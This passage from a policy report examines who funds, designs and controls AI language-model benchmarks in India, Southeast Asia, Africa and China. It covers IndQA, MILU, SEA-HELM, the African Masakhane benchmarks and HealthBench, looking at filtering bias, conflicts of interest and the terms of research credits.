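Japan and South Korea can each concentrate on one national language, but India has 22 official languages and Southeast Asia has more than 1,000 languages. Funders have paid for good tests in only a small share of these, so they have a lot of influence over which languages and subjects get tested.

Three benchmarks for these regions have very different owners. OpenAI built IndQA, a test of Indian culture and everyday life, with Indian experts (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) collects questions from Indian exams and comes from researchers at AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and at IBM's research laboratory in India. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of tests from AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme.

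| | IndQA | MILU | SEA-HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI | EkStep Foundation and Nilekani Philanthropies, both Indian | Singapore's National Research Foundation |
| Languages | 12, including English and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) | 11, including English | Five in 2025, seven in 2026 |
| Size | 2,278 questions | 79,617 questions | 26 datasets in 2025 |
| Source of questions | 261 Indian experts | Past exam papers | Existing datasets, translations and new questions |
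| Scoring | A model checks answers against experts' criteria | Multiple choice | Answer keys, automatic measures and automated judges |
| Who can change it | OpenAI | AI4Bharat, though others can keep using their copies | AI Singapore |

The benchmark owners are less separate from model developers than they appear in the table. Three of MILU's five authors work for IBM, which sells its own language models. AI Singapore also develops the SEA-LION models, which it tests with SEA-HELM.

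### How OpenAI chose the questions for IndQA

OpenAI said it started with India partly because the country is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The company's experts included a Telugu actor and screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who works on the temples of Odisha. They wrote hard questions in their own languages, each with an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of what a good answer should include or avoid. Each item on the list is worth a set number of points. A model checks which items an answer satisfies, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned.

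An automated judge has less scope for error with these lists than with a general instruction to decide whether an answer is acceptable. But IndQA includes Hindi and Telugu, and the Network's judges had particular trouble with both languages in July 2025, when no Indian institute took part.

OpenAI tested each candidate question on its strongest models at the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed, to leave room for improvement, because the best models already scored very high on older multilingual benchmarks.

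This filter makes it hard to compare OpenAI's models with anyone else's. Suppose two equally good models from different companies each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly. The first company throws out every question its own model got right, which leaves 400. The second company's model makes somewhat different mistakes and answers 150 of those correctly, so it scores 37.5 per cent while the first company's model scores about zero.

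IndQA's filter is milder than this, since a question could survive even if one of the models answered it well, but it also biases the results against OpenAI. The company warns that the filter could put all its models at a disadvantage, including GPT-5, yet it published a comparison of GPT-5 with other companies' models. If GPT-5 wins such a comparison, it does so despite the filter, but a narrow loss is very weak evidence that another model is better.

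OpenAI prefers to use IndQA to track progress within one family of models, and reports that its own models have improved significantly but still have a long way to go. The filter also affects this use, because OpenAI removed many of the questions GPT-4o could answer, which makes that model's score artificially low. A later model that was no better overall but failed on different questions would look like an improvement. Comparing two models released after the filtering would avoid most of this problem.

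The filter also changes what an absolute score means. A model that gets 40 per cent on IndQA may do much better on the questions that people in Chennai or Kolkata ask every day, because the filter removed the easy ones. A question with a mistaken ideal answer is also more likely to pass the filter than a sound one, because good models will be marked wrong on it. OpenAI had other experts review the questions, which should have caught some of these mistakes.

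OpenAI could fix much of this with little extra work by also scoring models on a random sample of questions drawn before filtering. It could also filter against models from several companies, so that the filtering doesn't penalise only one developer.

### Exam papers from every state

MILU needed hardly any newly written questions, because India holds an enormous number of exams. It drew on more than 150,000 questions from websites that publish old papers for university entrance, the civil service and other careers. State exams were especially useful because they are usually in the state's own language and cover its history, laws and festivals. MILU is modelled on the American benchmark MMLU, but where MMLU has a question about the US Supreme Court's decision in *Marbury v. Madison*, MILU has one about a decision by the government of Maharashtra.

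The questions cover 41 subjects, and the team wanted at least 100 per subject in each language. Where there were too few, it used GPT-4o to translate questions from the English-language exams. Translations make up a quarter of all the questions, but by the paper's counts they account for under 1 per cent in Hindi, 57 per cent in Gujarati, 69 per cent in Odia, 78 per cent in Malayalam and 83 per cent in Punjabi. The English originals come from Indian exams, so the Punjabi set doesn't test American law, but it probably contains less about Punjab than the overall share of translations would suggest.

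GPT-4o also got the highest average score, 74.7 per cent, against 67.7 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A rough check gives no evidence that GPT-4o benefited from reading its own translations. If it had, its lead over Gemini should be larger in the languages with the most translated questions, but the lead averages 7.1 points in those languages (Gujarati, Odia, Malayalam and Punjabi) and 7.3 points in the other six Indian languages.

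The comparison between closed and open-weight models is less reliable. For open-weight models, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. The closed models' APIs did not provide these probabilities, so those models had to write out their answers. The researchers also gave most of the open-weight models five worked examples first, but gave the closed models none because of the cost.

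The test method seems to affect scores. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 59.7 per cent on the English questions, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 46.2 per cent. Verma and colleagues attribute such drops to the style of the test, which does not suit a chatbot, rather than to a loss of knowledge.

Indian models did badly on the test. Krutrim, a closed Indian model, averaged 42.3 per cent. Most of the models that Indian teams had adapted to a single language scored between 23 and 30 per cent, when guessing would get about 25. One of these was Airavata, a Hindi model that scored 28.7 and was built by AI4Bharat, the group that published the test. KMMLU, a Korean-made test, also reported low scores for Korean models. All these scores date from 2024, and the models have since been superseded.

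AI4Bharat chose the questions in MILU and does not need OpenAI's permission to use them. It relied on OpenAI's models to produce the translations and to sort many of the questions by subject, and it took the format from American benchmarks. Anyone can download MILU, so AI4Bharat could not withdraw it even if its funders lost interest. But the exam papers it draws on were already online, so developers may have trained their models on them.

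### What SEA-HELM takes from Stanford

SEA-HELM began as BHASA and now takes its name from HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which Stanford University introduced in 2022. HELM is based on the idea that no single score can describe a model, so evaluators should run many tests under the same conditions and publish the results side by side. AI Singapore adopted this idea, and one of the SEA-HELM paper's ten authors works at the Stanford centre that runs HELM. The two projects have also linked their software.

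Many of the individual tests are imported too. Of the 26 datasets in the 2025 version, 11 are translations, mostly from English. One is based on IFEval, an American test of whether a model follows exact instructions. AI Singapore had to adapt it for other languages. The team dropped instructions to answer in capital letters, which Thai, Tamil and Burmese do not have, and replaced instructions to use a certain letter a certain number of times with instructions about numerals.

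The team then changed the scoring, because a model can follow an instruction and still reply in English. The new score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its answers in the right language. A model that follows 80 per cent of the instructions and uses the right language 90 per cent of the time scores 72 per cent.

Other parts are original rather than adapted from American tests. Linguists and native speakers wrote LINDSEA, which tests grammar and meaning in Indonesian and Tamil. AI Singapore worked with people from the Philippines to write KALAHI, a set of 150 situations that Filipinos might meet in daily life. The KALAHI team criticises cultural tests based on international opinion surveys, because outsiders often choose the survey questions.

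In the PAAI framework's terms, AI Singapore has framework authority as well as content authority, because it borrowed a design but decides what to keep and can change it without Stanford's approval. It depended on OpenAI in a more practical way, since the 2025 version scored conversations by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5. If OpenAI withdrew either model, AI Singapore would need a substitute, and new scores might no longer be comparable with old ones.

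The paper also reported only one run per model, with no margin of error. The 2026 version runs each model eight times and calculates confidence intervals, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The new version also adds Malay, Burmese and a safety test written for the region. The earlier safety section tested only whether models could recognise toxic language, and it did not cover Tamil.

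### AI Singapore as examiner and candidate

The same report uses SEA-HELM to present AI Singapore's newest models. AI Singapore built these by further training models from the American chip company Nvidia. On 15 September 2026, the larger one averaged 63.4 across the seven languages, compared with 49.3 for the Nvidia model it was built from.

SEA-HELM calculates these figures by first adjusting each result for guessing. A model that answers 40 per cent of four-option questions correctly is 15 points above chance, out of a possible 75, so it scores 20. SEA-HELM then averages the adjusted scores for each kind of ability, then for each language, and finally for the region, with every language counting equally.

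Equal weighting is defensible because it stops Indonesian from dominating the average, but a score weighted by population would have shown a smaller improvement. The new model gained 34.5 points in Tamil and 26.4 in Burmese but only 2.3 in Indonesian, which has far more speakers in the region than either. Tamil and Burmese account for more than 60 per cent of the average gain.

AI Singapore wrote the test, trained the model and published the result, and several people worked on both the test and the model. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest with IndQA, but AI Singapore's work was publicly funded. There is no sign that AI Singapore has abused its position. Its report shows that the larger model's safety scores fell in Indonesian and Filipino, and that the smaller one scored zero on Burmese culture. But a developer that writes both the training material and the test can unintentionally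 train its model for the test, and an outside group would be better placed to check whether the two overlap.

American developers have contributed in less direct ways. SEA-HELM uses a Google model to score translations. An earlier SEA-LION model, built on Google's Gemma, was among the best of its size in the 2025 results, and Nvidia shares credit for the 2026 models in the table of scores. Both papers acknowledge funding only from Singapore's National Research Foundation.

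### India's virtual institute

No national AI safety institute produced any of the three benchmarks. India's institute has no central laboratory. A government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), describes a "hub-and-spoke model" that connects universities, start-ups, established companies and government bodies. In March 2026, it reported that the institute's tools and frameworks were still in development.

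The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The mission's budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion), half the previous year's allocation, according to *Budget 2026 and AI* in India's World. The comparison overstates the cut, because the mission had probably not spent all of the earlier allocation. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights group, told ThePrint that the new budget was larger than the previous year's revised figure. He also said it was unclear how much the government had spent on the institute, which it first proposed as an ordinary body and later called virtual.

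*When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that computing power takes more than 40 per cent of the mission's spending, while funding for datasets and governance remains limited. Subsidised computers help Indian companies train models but do less for evaluation, which is often held back by a shortage of people who can write a good question in a language such as Odia and tell whether the answer is right.

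Spreading the institute across the country could be an advantage. A university in Tamil Nadu is a better place to write Tamil questions than an office in New Delhi, and AI4Bharat has shown what a university group can do. But the hub would need permanent staff and a dedicated budget to set common scoring rules, keep some questions secret and negotiate with developers.

### Singapore's institute and its corporate partners

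Singapore has a more settled arrangement. In May 2024, the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The university does the technical work, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy and deals with other countries. The institute has taken a leading role in the Network's joint tests and has worked with Canada's institute to study whether automated judges are consistent across languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page. It also runs testing workshops for other Asian countries.

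The centre has a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which also funds SEA-HELM. The grant runs for five years from October 2022 and covers all of the centre's research on digital trust, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. That is about S$10 million a year, only part of which can go to AI safety, so Singapore's influence in the Network owes little to the size of its budget. The centre also aims to help Singapore's "trust technology" industry grow, so, like Japan's institute, it has to promote an industry as well as test its products.

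Companies have a more formal role in the AI Verify Foundation, which is responsible for Moonshot, the software that Singapore used in the joint tests. The Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary wholly owned by IMDA. According to the Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its premier members are IMDA, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Resaro, a testing company. Seven of the nine are American technology companies, including Red Hat, which IBM owns. OpenAI and Anthropic are not premier members.

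When the Foundation started, Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) said the premier members would "guide the strategic directions" of AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already advised on the toolkit's design. The group that helped with Moonshot was more varied and included a hospital company and a telecoms company from Singapore, the US-based consortium MLCommons, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's research arm.

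IMDA owns the Foundation and can presumably overrule its members. But like the Japanese developers behind JAI-Trust, the members have little reason to propose a test that would embarrass them all. The Foundation's testing programme for companies has a similar weakness, since participants can keep regulators out. Google has also worked with IMDA and two other Singaporean agencies on a white paper about how governments should use AI agents, according to AAP's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*.

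Moonshot itself is harder for any company to control because its code is open and an institute can load its own questions into it. A country that distrusts the Foundation's members can use the software without following their advice.

### Money and influence over training

Developers can pay for work that universities cannot afford. OpenAI recruited 261 specialists for the 2,278 questions in IndQA, while AI4Bharat drew on old exam papers for MILU and had volunteers check them by hand. MILU's multiple-choice format is also unlike what people ask chatbots. A Marathi speaker's request for help with a wedding speech, for example, is closer to IndQA, which requires written answers, than to anything in MILU.

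The developer can also act on what it finds. If IndQA shows that a model is weak in Kannada, the company can order better training data, whereas a university that publishes the same finding may get no response. This is probably the best argument for tests like IndQA, and Kannada speakers benefit from a better model whoever owns the questions.

AI Singapore's experience shows how much harder it is for an outside group to act on a test result than for the model's developer. The Nvidia models break Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION model did, which makes those languages harder for the models to learn and use. Nvidia could have fixed this at the start. AI Singapore identified the problem but left it alone, because a fix would have meant altering the foundations of a model that Nvidia had already trained.

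The main argument for local control is that outsiders may leave out subjects that matter locally. IndQA's categories include architecture, food, films, religion and sport, but not medicine or farming. MILU has a section on health and includes a question about what help small farmers can get from a government scheme. A company that wants to please its users may reasonably start with culture, but a health ministry would have different priorities. Local benchmarks have gaps too. MILU leaves out India's smaller languages because exam questions in them were hard to find.

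A public body also needs to keep a test unchanged for longer than a developer does. OpenAI has good reason to replace IndQA once its models do well on it, but an Indian regulator might want to run the same questions on every company's models for years, to see whether new versions get worse at Odia.

The company that funds a benchmark does not have to control it. OpenAI could pay Indian experts to write questions and hand them to an Indian body, which would filter them, keep some of them secret and publish every company's scores. OpenAI would still learn where its models are weak. India's institute is the obvious candidate, but it would first need a published budget.

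## Evaluation projects in Africa

Researchers in several African countries have built and run AI tests on grants, free credits and unpaid work. Adan and colleagues used their PAAI framework to examine how much independence such arrangements allowed in twelve projects. They found that control over a test's design alone gave a team partial independence at most. For more, the team also needed control over the money, computers and model access. This general finding is weaker than it sounds, but the projects are worth knowing about.

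### How the study chose and rated its cases

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for projects from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable and concern African languages, institutions, users or settings. It also needed enough public documentation to answer at least two of the framework's four questions.

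Three researchers independently coded every project, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They don't report how often they agreed at first, so readers can't tell how much the ratings depended on judgement.

| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the ten-language joint test | Others | Others | None |
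| Kenya in the joint test of agents | Partly Kenya | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech study of medical models | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura | African researchers | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | African researchers | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African researchers | Others | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | African researchers | Partly the team | Partial |
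| Sunbird AI's speech study | African researchers | The team | High |
| SAfriSenti | African researchers | The team | High |
| Kenyan critique of HealthBench | African researchers | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African researchers | None used | Analysis only |

The sample is not exhaustive. The paper's example search terms are in English, and the African lead institutions, apart from pan-African networks, are all in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Rwanda.

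A shortage of computers does not explain every low rating. In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and a Spanish team used them to test and adapt its own image model. The team needed only one consumer graphics card. Ten co-authors from African institutions got credit for collecting images, but none had a documented part in the design or analysis.

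### Three benchmarks built on translated tests

Three of the benchmarks came out of Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages. One of them, *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024), used professional translators to put two English tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One test, ARC-Easy, has multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The other, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that check whether a model repeats common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance.

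Translators could skip or flag a question that did not work in their language. But translating a test does not add questions about misconceptions that are common in Kano or Durban but unknown in California. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that both original tests lean heavily towards the United States and Europe.

OpenAI paid for the development of the datasets and gave the team free credits to query its models. Three of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and the team thanks other OpenAI staff for discussions that helped shape the research's direction. Three of the four closed models tested were OpenAI's.

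*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 African languages, though not every language has every test. The tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another, solve school maths problems, and answer general-knowledge questions from the American benchmark MMLU. The team used only five of MMLU's subjects, including geography and international law, because it considered them culturally neutral and easier to translate. This selection avoided the American history questions that the Network's pilot had imported, but the team added none on African history.

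GPT-4o solved 78.8 per cent of the maths problems in Swahili but only 8.8 per cent in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Part of the difficulty was understanding the questions. When software first translated the problems into English, the average score of the open-weight model Gemma 2 27B rose from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent. GPT-4o's average fell from 52.6 to 42.6 per cent, probably because the translation software introduced errors that GPT-4o would not have made.

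*AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023, since updated with newer models), is the largest of the three benchmarks. It combines 22 datasets covering 64 languages and 15 tasks. These datasets include all three IrokoBench tests and Uhura's science questions, so the three benchmarks' results do not independently confirm one another. Most languages are also thinly covered, with 60 per cent appearing in fewer than five datasets.

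Some of AfroBench's material comes from Africa. One dataset contains tweets that a model must classify as hateful, merely abusive or neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled a Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless as merely abusive, and labelled it hateful only after the researchers gave it five examples.

The table compares scores in African languages with scores in English. The AfroBench figures come from a cheaper version of the benchmark, which covers seven tasks and 14 African languages.

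| Test | Best closed model | African languages | English | Gemma 2 27B, African languages | Gemma 2 27B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uhura, science | o1-preview | 92.4 | 99.5 | 42.9 | 95.0 |
| Uhura, truthfulness | o1-preview | 69.3 | 82.5 | 43.5 | 73.6 |
| IrokoBench, average | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 86.9 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| AfroBench-Lite, average | GPT-4o | 66.0 | 85.1 | 43.5 | 80.6 |

Gemma scored close to the best closed models in English but at least 20 points below them in African languages. A national institute that tests only open-weight models, because it can do so without the developer's permission, would get a misleading picture of the products that people in Lagos or Addis Ababa use.

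Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Ojo and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4, which are also out of date. Scores rose quickly even within Uhura's results. On the science questions, GPT-4 averaged 49.5 per cent in the African languages, GPT-4o 77.0 and o1-preview 92.4. Those questions are probably now too easy to be a useful test of the best models. The same three models scored 45.4, 58.1 and 69.3 on truthfulness, which left more room for improvement.

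### The terms of free credits

IrokoBench received a grant from the Lacuna Fund (which pays for datasets), a research grant from the Canadian company Cohere, and credits from Oracle, OpenAI and Google. Each of the five sources had its own application and end date. Adan and colleagues collected the published terms of such programmes in December 2025.

| Provider | Duration and renewal | Rules on publication | Used by |
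|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One project, no stated duration; new application at OpenAI's discretion | Not disclosed; usage policy applies | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench |
| Anthropic | One project; new application | Not disclosed; usage policy applies | Uhura |
| Google | Credits expire each cycle; competitive reapplication | Not disclosed | AfroBench, IrokoBench |
| Microsoft | As long as the credit agreement; new application | Not disclosed | Lelapa AI |
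| Oracle | One project; by application | Not disclosed | IrokoBench |
| Cohere | One grant cycle; competitive | Not disclosed | IrokoBench |
| Lacuna Fund | One grant cycle; competitive | Data must be open and results public | IrokoBench |
| Hewlett Foundation | One grant cycle, possibly several years | Generally permissive for academic work | Sunbird AI |

No programme renews automatically. There is also no obvious African alternative. Adan and colleagues found no documented research access programme at Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company.

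The need to reapply for credits can influence research even if no one makes a threat. Suppose a team has used its credits to measure a chatbot's accuracy in Hausa and is choosing its next study. It could compare accuracy in three more languages, or it could try to get the chatbot to help with fraud in Hausa. Unlike the accuracy study, the fraud study might break the provider's usage policy and would probably embarrass the company that decides on the team's next application. A sensible team with two doctoral students to support might well choose the accuracy study, and no record would show that it had considered the other.

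Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry face pressure even without censorship, but they do not document a case in these projects. Bayes and colleagues published results unfavourable to their sponsor, including a 22-point drop in GPT-4o's truthfulness from English to the African languages.

Credits have a more visible effect on which models get tested. The main AfroBench results include only two closed models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, and both companies had given the team credits. Each model cost about $2,500 to test. Ojo and colleagues acknowledge that cost biased their choice of models and tasks. If a developer doesn't offer credits, its models may therefore not be tested in African languages at all.

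The Lacuna Fund requires open data, which lets other researchers check and reuse a benchmark but also lets developers train on its questions. Ojo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models they tested had already been trained on the data. A team that wanted to keep some questions secret would need an exemption or a different funder.

### Tests on the researchers' own terms

The two projects with high ratings did not test commercial chatbots. *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced African languages using pre-trained language models* (Mabokela, Primus and Celik, 2025) describes SAfriSenti, a collection of 115,994 tweets in Sepedi, Setswana, Sesotho, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The task is to decide whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral.

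The team at two Johannesburg universities used a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card and rented extra capacity from Google and Amazon. Three unpaid volunteers for each language labelled tweets, and the researchers trained several small, freely available models on the data. A combination of two models built for African languages performed best. Its average score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was above 63 for Sepedi, Setswana and Sesotho and above 77 for isiXhosa and isiZulu.

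The labelling may partly explain that difference. For the first three languages, native speakers labelled every tweet. For isiXhosa and isiZulu, the team first used software that looked for emotional words and emojis, and people then labelled about 12,200 of the 70,500 tweets. The isiZulu test set has 9,007 tweets, but people labelled only 7,112 isiZulu tweets, so the software must have supplied some of the test labels. Because the team left the emojis in the text, a model could have scored well by learning the software's rules, without understanding much isiZulu.

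The emoji ratings came from tweets in 13 European languages and Arabic, and the team used Google Translate to translate many of the emotional words from English lists. The team had its own computer but still relied on other people's ideas about how feelings are expressed in writing.

The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI tested how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe an African language (*How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, 2025). It used Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI. After training on 50 hours of Kinyarwanda, Whisper made fewer than 13 errors per 100 words, and after 200 hours fewer than 10. In Kikuyu, bad transcripts in the data accounted for 38.6 per cent of the cases with many errors, so more careful transcription might help as much as more recordings.

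These results are useful to anyone who wants to build a local speech service. But Sunbird and the Johannesburg team could work independently largely because they chose to study models they could download. A team that wants to test how a commercial chatbot handles Yoruba must use the developer's service, even if it has plenty of its own computing power.

### The Kenyan critique of HealthBench

African researchers can also challenge a test without running a model. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring answers.

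*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), by Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues from the Kenyan technology company Qhala, criticises HealthBench. According to Adan and colleagues, its complaints are that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases, and assumes Western clinical practice. Mutisya and colleagues propose scoring answers against clinical guidelines, and drew on those of Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization.

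In HealthBench, an answer is correct if it meets criteria written by physicians, while the Kenyan critics consider it correct if it follows the best available evidence as local health authorities apply it. For example, a parent in western Kenya who describes a child's fever should be told that the child needs a malaria test. In Ohio, that advice would usually be a distraction unless the family had been travelling.

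HealthBench used physicians from 60 countries, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American test. Its defenders could also argue that guidelines go out of date, differ between countries and rarely explain how to talk to a frightened parent, which physicians can judge. Still, a global panel does not ensure that someone who treats malaria wrote the criteria for a question about fever. The critics seem right that an answer's correctness can depend on where the patient is, but this is a reason to keep the physicians' criteria and add local guidelines to them.

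Others have raised similar objections. *MDIA* (2026) notes a possible conflict of interest when the organisation that provides a medical benchmark also sells models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical test with Chinese cases, says HealthBench is written in English for a global audience and does not cover Chinese guidelines. HealthBench also lets an answer's strengths make up for its failures, while *ClinConsensus* requires an answer to meet enough criteria together. An otherwise thorough answer with one dangerous omission could therefore do well on HealthBench and fail on *ClinConsensus*.

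The Chinese researchers built their alternative, but the Kenyan one is still a proposal. Adan and colleagues could not establish whether the team behind it had, or looked for, the resources to carry it out.

### What the ratings can prove

The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, but Adan and colleagues argue that the cases are still informative because no team with design authority alone was rated above "partial" for independence.

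But Adan and colleagues' coding rules made any other result impossible. A team gets a partial rating if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw. It gets a high rating only if it also controls the running of the tests. A team that relied on OpenAI's credits would therefore have been rated partial even if it had regularly published severe criticism of OpenAI. To show that the dependence does harm, researchers would need evidence of abandoned questions, softened findings or lost access. Adan and colleagues record that the Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench teams all published independently.

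The study also seems to apply unevenly its rule that credits count as partial control and grants count as the evaluator's own funds. Following this rule, it rates Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained and tested a small model on free Microsoft credits, as "partial". The three Masakhane benchmarks also ran on credits, and one of them, IrokoBench, had a Lacuna grant too, but the study rates all three as "external", perhaps because Lelapa tested its own model while the others needed access to someone else's. That distinction is sensible, but it isn't the stated rule. Under the stated rule, all three would have partial control, and the study would have no example of a team that ran models with only design authority.

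Uhura's other rating is debatable too. Adan and colleagues class its design as African-led, although OpenAI employees were among the authors and OpenAI paid for the datasets. Changing this one rating to shared would move Uhura into the study's category of extractive collaboration, alongside Kenya's part in the joint tests. That would be harsh on the Masakhane researchers, who did most of the work on the languages.

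### If American money counts as dependence

Sunbird AI's high rating depends on the rule about grants, because the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for its computing. If independence also required having no American funders, Sunbird would lose that rating, and only SAfriSenti would pass among the six projects in which African researchers led the design and ran models.

| Project | American support | Does an American supporter sell AI models? |
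|---|---|---|
| Uhura | OpenAI | Yes |
| AfroBench | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| IrokoBench | OpenAI, Google, Oracle, and the Lacuna Fund's American co-founders | Yes |
| Lelapa AI | Microsoft | Yes |
| Sunbird AI | Hewlett Foundation | No |
| SAfriSenti | No specific funding | Not applicable |

Even SAfriSenti depended on American companies. The team had no source of tweets other than Twitter's interface for academics, which it used from late 2021 to early 2023, before the platform changed its rules. It also rented computing from Google and Amazon as an ordinary customer, which is a weaker form of dependence because it could have rented elsewhere.

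A ban on American money would be too blunt. The Hewlett Foundation does not sell speech models and had no obvious interest in how well Whisper did, whereas OpenAI had an interest in Uhura's results. The amounts matter too. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on a high-end graphics chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour, so Sunbird could have paid for the chip time itself if the foundation had withdrawn. An American foundation can more easily influence which projects begin than what they find.

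A modest African budget could remove some of this dependence. The full AfroBench evaluation cost about $6,200 for two closed models and a commercial service that runs open ones. Testing ten new closed models a year at the same prices would cost $25,000. Translation is not very expensive either: Adelani and colleagues paid $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa for 1,020 items of one test. The larger expense is permanent staff who can write new questions, check the scoring and repeat the tests when models change.

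None of the twelve projects combined a permanent team, its own computers and a mandate lasting several years. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but they found no record of dedicated computers. The institute would not need its own computers to test closed models through an API, because those models run on the developers' machines. It could start by repeating AfroBench in Kiswahili and Kikuyu, and if it paid for access, it would not have to justify the next round in an application.

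## China's separate system of tests

Unlike most countries, China has companies that train models close to the frontier, its own AI chips, public research money and several large testing organisations. In July 2026, the ranking site Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world. By September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). China is outside the Network, which left it out from the start, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted. Chinese evaluators can do a lot without American permission, but some work for laboratories that also train models, and nearly all depend on the state.

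### Who tests and who builds models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes, does no testing itself, though several of its members test models. It made its debut in Paris in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name means "network". Its main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

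| Organisation | Backing | Testing work | Trains its own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Government support, though the exact relationship is unclear | None of its own | No |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Safety tests and technical standards | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | National and Beijing city governments | FlagEval, a testing platform and leaderboard | Yes |
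| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly public money | OpenCompass, testing software and a leaderboard; tests for catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Concordia AI (not a government body) | Describes itself as an independent social enterprise | Monitors the risks of Chinese and foreign models | No |

The members' safety tests range from checks for answers that harm China's national image to checks for help with dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They also explain that China chose a network so that the government did not have to choose between rival institutions. The drawback was that, in mid-2025, no single body had the British institute's job of testing new models and publishing the results.

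The people who test AI models in China also overlap with those who develop them. CnAISDA's address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models.

### Competitors that run the leaderboards

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the Intern family of models and ranks other developers' models on OpenCompass. BAAI likewise trains models and ranks those of other developers on FlagEval. Either could favour its own models without cheating, because whoever runs a leaderboard chooses the tests, the prompts and the weight of each subject. The Network's pilot showed how much prompts alone can affect results. A laboratory that has spent a year improving its model's scientific reasoning may also sincerely believe that this subject deserves more weight.

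OpenCompass offers two partial protections. Its code is open, so a rival can rerun the public tests and dispute a score. Its ranking also uses private questions, which other companies cannot train on. But the private questions also worsen the conflict, because the laboratory that runs the leaderboard is the only developer that could see them. The laboratory would need to separate the people who write the questions from the people who train Intern, or leave Intern out of the ranking.

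CAICT trains no models, so it could hold the test questions instead, but it belongs to the ministry that promotes Chinese industry. Developers, evaluators and state bodies also sit on the same AI security committee, which Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other companies initiated. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* lists BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the national internet emergency centre among its first 58 members.

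### Chinese exams in an American format

The best-known Chinese knowledge tests use the format of an American test, MMLU, with different questions. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share of right answers. C-Eval, which researchers mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities published in 2023, uses the same format for 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional exams. CMMLU, from the same year, covers 67 subjects.

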